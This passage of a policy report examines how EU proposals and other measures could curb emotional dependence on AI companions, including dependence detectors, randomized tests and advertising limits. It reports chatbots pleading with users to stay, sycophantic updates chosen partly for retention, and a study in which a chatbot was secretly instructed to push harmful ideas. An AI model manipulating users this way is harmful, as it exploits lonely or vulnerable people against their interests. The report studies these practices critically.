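The exception works best for a single alarming message. A company could store a short warning that the girl had mentioned suicide and discard the rest of the conversation. The chatbot would then respond carefully on Tuesday but couldn't ask about her friend.

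Gradual warning signs are harder to handle. A boy might mention in September that he has been skipping lunch, in October that he has quit football, and in November that nobody would notice if he disappeared. The first two remarks might not have seemed relevant to safety at the time. The company could keep all his conversations and search them after the third remark, but it would hold the kind of archive that worries the Commission and that Character.AI tried to sell in its bankruptcy.

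It is also unclear how much attachment a limit on memory would prevent. The trials that varied a chatbot's warmth or flattery did not test the effect of memory separately, and many of GPT-4o's users were attached to its manner, which such a limit would not change. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as an earlier conversation. If the rule did not apply within a single chat, a child could keep one open for a month and the companion would remember everything in it. New York avoids this loophole by also covering personal information that is more than twelve hours old.

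### The Digital Fairness Act's bans

The KIDS Act would do little for adults, who would have to rely on the Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that the existing directive predates the attention economy and in-app purchases, and that unfair online practices put people's mental and physical wellbeing at risk as well as their money.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes two clarifications that would help in a case about a companion that begs a user to stay. Article 3 states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which is currently only the Commission's non-binding reading of the law. Article 5 recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the misfortune or circumstance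 must be serious enough to impair the person's judgement. That would probably cover a woman whose husband has just died, but not everyone who is lonely. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed or operated in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would apply to every trader with an online interface. The DSA already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms, so it may not cover an app where users talk only to a chatbot. A companion's words probably count as part of its interface, because the conversation is most of what people interact with in a chatbot, although a company might argue that the interface consists only of the screen and buttons.

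The Act would also blacklist ten deceptive designs, making them illegal in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The last resembles an AI companion pleading every time its user says goodbye, since staying would count as a transactional decision. A single plea would be harder to fit into that category. But the Commission could add designs to the blacklist without a new law, such as hints that a departing user is about to miss something, the tactic that kept people longest in the farewell experiments.

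The Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state. The Commission could enforce parts of it itself, and could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $2.1 billion, based on its projected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion.

The Act would do less about advertising that exploits what people confide to a chatbot. Article 12 would ban advertisements targeted by profiling when the trader is reasonably certain the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses specially protected data, such as data about health or religion. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this out.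 Loneliness is not a protected category of data, so a company might still be able to target a user because he seems lonely.

### An off switch for adults

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily streaks. Companies would mainly have to let people switch them off. A leaked draft would have covered AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong interaction, according to Cailian Press's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, writing after publication, describes the final article as covering "certain AI interactions". The draft suggests the Commission had AI companions in mind, along with assistants that behave like them. Article 17 is much less certain to cover an assistant that merely ends every answer with an unnecessary question.

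Under the two proposals, an AI companion designed to make a 17-year-old emotionally dependent would be illegal. The company could use the same design with her once she turned 18, as long as she could switch it off and it did not amount to manipulation under Article 10.

An off switch lets adults stay attached to an AI companion if they want to. A widow could keep a companion that says it missed her, and a man who regrets his late nights could choose plainer goodbyes in advance. But people have to notice a design before they think of switching it off, and in experiments they often missed the milder kinds of manipulation.

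"Off" is also easier to define for autoplay than for a companion, whose warmth can appear in every sentence. A company could offer a switch that removed the hearts and pet names but left the companion's pleading in place. Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with the Act's digital fairness rules, might stop the most obvious evasions, such as hiding the switch.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, argues that the Act leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. The closest comparison is cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. People then blamed privacy law for the nuisance. An off switch could fail the same way if each app has its own confusing menu.

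The Commission had considered switching these features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the public consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. These respondents had chosen to take part and already supported action, so they may not represent the public.

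Adults could choose whether to use a feature under either default, so respect for their choices does not explain why the Commission preferred an off switch to a default-off rule. The default matters mainly for people who never open the settings. A default-off rule would greatly reduce companies' revenue only if many users left the features off, so the worry about business models implies that many people use them without having chosen them.

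Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some of the features in Article 17 might already be illegal under the bans on manipulative interfaces and unfair practices, even when users can turn them off. If the final law does not answer this, a company accused of manipulation could argue that legislators had approved its feature as long as users could turn it off.

### Objections and estimates

ITIF makes the opposite complaint, that the Commission has no clinical evidence for regulating these features at all. Article 17 depends on compulsive or excessive use rather than a diagnosis, so regulators could apply it without such evidence, but they would have no clinical threshold for excessive use.

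Technology companies also argue that the Act is unnecessary, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2026), which monitors lobbying, accuses major ones of trying to weaken or stop it. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents the view of CCIA, an industry group, that the proposal duplicates existing rules despite the Commission's promise to cut red tape. Apple, Google and TikTok made a similar case during the consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Existing law does already prohibit many of these designs. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts this but replies that the designs have spread anyway, because authorities must prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time. A blacklist would remove much of that work.

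The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, about €30 per person in the EU. The figure includes the value of lost time, which is hard to treat as an injury under American consumer law. Calculating that value requires putting a price on hours that people may partly have enjoyed. The estimate also covers the whole Act, including subscriptions and influencer marketing, so it doesn't show how much harm chatbots cause.

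The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law estimated that unfair practices online cause at least €7.9 billion of harm a year, and that complying with the existing rules costs businesses at most €737 million a year. The new Act would add the cost of redesigning products. Companies that sell advertising would also lose revenue if people spent less time on their services, and an estimate of compliance spending does not include that loss.

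### The next steps

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must now each agree a position on both proposals. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, which both must approve. Either could change the parts on chatbots. The Parliament may favour stricter rules, since it called for a law against addictive design in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act*). Some of the Act's critics also want stricter rules, and *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes an accusation that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros".

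The DSA entered into force 23 months after it was proposed. At that pace, the KIDS Act would enter into force in August 2028 and the Digital Fairness Act in October 2028. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months later, so adults might not have a legal right to turn off pleading messages from an AI companion until October 2029.

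## Whether dependence can be measured and the incentive changed

To enforce China's ban on inducing dependence or the EU's proposed KIDS Act, an authority has to show that a product makes people dependent or is likely to. Companies may also earn more from dependent users, which would give them a reason to replace each banned design with a new one.

### Why one reply shows so little

A chatbot's "I'm always here for you" may greatly comfort a woman on the night of her father's funeral. The same sentence may be part of a serious problem if she reads it every night for a year and has stopped answering her friends' calls. The difference is how often she comes back, whether she has tried to stop, and who she no longer sees.

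Company safety tests often score single replies. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from a test of emotional reliance, which uses a model to check whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a test can detect a reply that tells a user to cut off his friends, but ChatGPT could pass it every time even if some users became more dependent over several months.

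Nguyen and colleagues looked for dependence in longer chat records donated by Replika and Character.AI users. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may signal emotional overreliance, including treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, turning to it for comfort, letting it settle emotional questions, and claiming that only it can meet the user's needs. A separate list covers 35 harms to the user, particular relationships or wider social life.

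Three to five people coded each conversation independently. Their median agreement was 0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These are respectable scores for such a subjective task. The coders found signs of overreliance in only 9.8% of users' messages, and five conversations contained 61% of those messages. The most common sign was sharing one's private life, which many contented users also do. Only five messages suggested that the user had no need to talk to other people, and only one showed the user returning compulsively to the chatbot.

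Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. They missed every instance of the other two, compulsive return and having no need for other people, which are arguably the clearest signs of dependence on the list.

A larger share of the detectors' alarms would also be false in real use. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, but users turned to the chatbot for emotional support in only about 1.4% of real messages. If a detector caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other messages, 82% of its alarms in the test set would be right. Among 10,000 real messages, it would raise 126 correct alarms and 493 false ones, so about 20% would be right.

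Many of the donated records were also too short to show a habit. Among the 63 users whose files had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But privacy limits confined the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't follow users over time.

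Longer records might not justify a diagnosis either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review which concluded that the 12 studies it examined do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Regulators would do better to measure what people do and whether they can stop.

### Warnings during a conversation

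Software can also warn users about manipulation as it happens, without judging whether they are dependent. SHIELD, a language model that supervises an AI companion, cut inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% across five chatbots, according to *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025). It left 95% of appropriate replies alone, but more than a third of its interventions were mistaken. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that its developers tested it on single, invented exchanges rather than with real users.

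Their own tool, AI Watchdog, is an animated dog that sits beside the chat. When it detects a dark pattern, it barks, names the pattern and prompts the user to reconsider. People without the tool followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, and people who got warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. For example, half of the first group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, compared with 13% of the second. Making people type a response to each warning did not help, perhaps because it was annoying. The warnings worked even though about a third of them came at points where the script contained no manipulation. However, each group had only 30 people, and users may learn to ignore the warnings if they see them every day.

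In a larger experiment, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to push a harmful idea, such as taking big risks with money. About half of them had a tool that labelled the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the others' did.

But this tool could read the chatbot's plan for each reply. When the researchers gave a classifier only the conversation, it barely agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another. The 78% is therefore what a tool could achieve with full disclosure, and an independent browser extension would probably do much worse. A company could disclose its instructions to a chatbot, but it would have no plan to disclose if the chatbot had learned to manipulate users in training.

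### A test that a regulator could order

A regulator could avoid having to spot dependence in transcripts by comparing what happens to people who use different versions of a product. To find out whether a companion's guilt-inducing goodbyes make people dependent, it could order the following test:

1. The company prepares two versions that differ only in how they answer a farewell. One keeps the current replies, and the other simply says goodbye. The regulator's staff say goodbye to both versions a few hundred times to confirm the difference.
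2. Software randomly gives one version or the other to each adult who agrees to take part, for at least three months. New and long-standing users form separate groups, since a habit may be easier to prevent than to break.
3. The company supplies usage records, and independent researchers survey the participants each month.
4. The researchers compare the two groups, including people who quit, against thresholds that the regulator set in advance.

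| Outcome | How to measure it | Possible sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Company logs across all devices | Longer use, especially late at night |
| Attempts to cut down | Cancellations, deletions and time limits that users later reverse; survey answers | More failed attempts |
| Contact with people | Survey or diary | Fewer meetings and calls |
| Willingness to check answers | Clicks on sources; a set task that includes wrong answers | Fewer checks and more errors accepted |

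Time spent is ambiguous evidence of dependence, because people also stay longer with a product they enjoy. Failed attempts to cut down are better evidence. If 6% of people shown guilt-inducing goodbyes tried and failed to cut down, compared with 4% of the others, the feature would account for 240,000 such people on an app with 12 million users. These goodbyes probably have little effect on whether people check the AI's answers, but that would be important to measure in a test of flattery.

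Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to give up ChatGPT for two weeks, which shows that outside researchers can run experiments on real chatbot use. But they could only take away the whole product, because only the company can remove one feature and leave the rest.

Companies also have enough users to detect small effects. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people per group, and detecting 0.01, the average effect in the earlier example of rare but serious harm, takes about 160,000. Usage records could easily cover that many people, but monthly surveys would be expensive.

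Only the company has complete records of when people started and stopped using its product, which version each person used, what instructions the model received and how earlier A/B tests turned out. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, notes that companies already collect usage data for their own purposes, so the issue is whether they must share it. These records do not show whether a user wanted to stop or saw less of her friends, so the test also needs a survey.

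Most of the test doesn't require reading private conversations, because timestamps are enough to measure how long someone stayed after saying goodbye. Continuous monitoring for signs of dependence is more intrusive. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it could become surveillance, and that companies could use what they learn to increase engagement.

Exposing people to something likely to harm them is usually unethical. This test largely avoids that problem if the feature is already on sale, because half the participants keep what they had and the rest get a gentler version. The test would be harder to justify for an untried feature or for children. The researchers would also need a plan for participants in danger and a rule for stopping early. Goutbeek reports that in the EU, anyone studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients must treat it as a medical device, which requires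 registration and approval, although the same patients can already use it freely.

### Advertising limits and a duty of loyalty

Even a good test identifies designs that create dependence only one at a time. Six proposals would instead change how much companies gain or lose from dependence. Their effects differ between a companion funded by subscriptions and an assistant funded by advertising.

| Proposal | Subscription companion | Advertising-funded assistant |
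|---|---|---|
| Limits on advertising | Little effect unless it adds advertisements | Less to gain from intimate conversations |
| Duty of loyalty | No keeping subscribers against their own interests | No prolonging use against users' interests |
| Approval and recall | Could block the whole product | Could remove one feature from a wider product |
| Published metrics | Show whether retention decided a release | Also show whether advertising revenue did |
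| Portable memories | Easier to leave, but the character stays behind | Easier to leave, with less lost |
| Liability for design | Could bankrupt a small company | A cost that a large company can absorb |

Goutbeek would ban advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To keep its advertisements, a company would have to show that its product does not respond to therapeutic concerns or simulate empathy. OpenAI would therefore have to make ChatGPT colder or give up the product's advertising revenue. The proposal is much stricter than OpenAI's own rule against advertisements near mental health conversations.

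YouTube offers a partial precedent. It stopped personalised advertising on children's videos in 2020 after a settlement with the FTC, and Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that children's channels then produced about 13% less content. AI companies would probably also invest less in intimate conversations if those conversations earned less. That would protect some dependent users but take comfort away from others.

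Advertising also pays for free access. Goutbeek replies that AI therapy that works should get medical approval and reach patients through healthcare, and that people lose little if they can't get free therapy that doesn't work. But a student who uses free ChatGPT for homework and comfort could lose help with both if free access ended.

Goutbeek's fallback is to ban paid influence inside a chatbot's answers, which no major provider was selling in April 2026. Labelling paid influence may not be enough to protect users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one person in four noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Because no company yet depends on the revenue, the narrower ban would be easy to pass but would change little at first.

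A duty of loyalty would require companies to put users' interests ahead of their own, as lawyers must do for clients. Bernstein describes a Virginia bill that would stop platforms from putting engagement or retention ahead of users' wellbeing, and a North Carolina bill that would forbid them from fostering emotional dependence by any means. Unlike a limit on advertising, such a duty would also apply to subscriptions.

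There is some evidence from finance that loyalty duties work. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, across US states. Customers' risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher where advisers had a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. But courts have no measure of an AI companion's effect on someone's life comparable to an investment's return. Without evidence from something like the randomised test, a company could defend almost any warm design by saying its users wanted it.

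### Approval before sale and recall

Bernstein argues that a company offering a safer, less engaging chatbot will lose users to its rivals, so every company needs to face the same minimum standard. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion has adequate guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. A regulator could order a recall of products already on sale. The recall could be a remote update that removes the harmful feature, like the updates carmakers already send to connected cars.

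Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies cooperate because regulators can force them to. A regulator's refusal to approve a product need not be final. More than a third of US drug applications receive a letter listing problems to fix, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

Approval suits drugs better than chatbots because a drug's formula stays the same once approved, while a company may change its chatbot's manner several times a year. Repeated trials would cost more than most companion apps earn, which would leave the market to the largest companies. Bernstein's standard may also be stricter than intended. People who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks spent more time with others, so an assistant that people use mainly for work could fail a test of whether it displaces relationships.

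Recalling a single feature is more practical, because the regulator could act on evidence from real use. It could still hurt attached users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some people grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. An update that removed only the pleading would probably upset them less than a new model.

### Published metrics, portable memories and liability

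Regulators could also require companies to publish the measures they use to choose between versions of a model, and how each version scored. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, outsiders could not see that the results in its favour included one on whether users came back daily. A company could still choose a version on such grounds, but it would have to defend the choice.

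Goutbeek also wants independent ratings, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Cars with five stars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than cars with two, although the two groups may have had different kinds of drivers. After the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and its maker withdrew it. Chatbot ratings might have less effect, because many users like flattery, whereas car buyers want protection in a crash. Parents, employers and app stores may give the ratings more weight than users do.

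Portable memories would let users take what a chatbot knows about them to a competitor. Park (2011) found that US mobile companies cut prices on plans with more minutes by roughly 5–7% after customers gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched companies. Because a chatbot's character is harder to move than its stored facts, companies might respond to portability by competing harder on personality. Users could also expose their secrets to a careless new provider by transferring their memories. Portability may be most useful alongside product recalls. Goutbeek argues that an unsafe product would be easier to shut down if its users could move to another one more easily.

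Liability for design probably helped persuade Character.AI to end open-ended chats with minors, but it can also drive useful products off the market. Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986, blaming liability costs, and resumed production only after Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1994.

### Training on feedback, and where users might go

Changing how companies earn money would not be enough if users' ratings teach chatbots to encourage dependence, which could happen even at a company that sells no advertising. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. They also tested a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training. Its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes scored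 the riskier answer higher.

Neither limiting advertising nor making memories portable directly addresses training on user approval. Published metrics would reveal the practice if they had to include the ratings used in training as well as those used to choose a release. A duty of loyalty could forbid a company to train on approval when it knows that doing so harms users, and a recall could force it to retrain the model. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent only the most serious harms.

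Companies could also ask users for ratings later. Some Claude users sent personal messages that the chatbot had written and then regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given that day would not have reflected the regret, but a rating given a month later might have. But Sharma and colleagues note that people may have a lasting wish to defer to AI, in which case later ratings would not remove the problem.

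Approval and recall are the most likely to push people towards less regulated products, because they can take away a companion that someone still wants. A strict ban on advertising could have the same effect on people who can't pay, and a loyalty duty might too if it made companions noticeably colder. Portable memories would make it easier to move to a better product or a worse one. Publishing metrics carries the least risk because it doesn't change the product.

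To deal with companies that operate from abroad, Bernstein would make Apple and Google remove illegal apps from their US stores and would restrict payments to the companies, as the United States has done with online gambling. That would stop many casual users but not people who run a freely available model on their own computers, and some GPT-4o users have already tried to rebuild their companions. The people most attached to a companion may therefore be the hardest to protect by removing it, which is a reason to start with features, such as guilt-inducing goodbyes, that a company can remove while keeping the companion.
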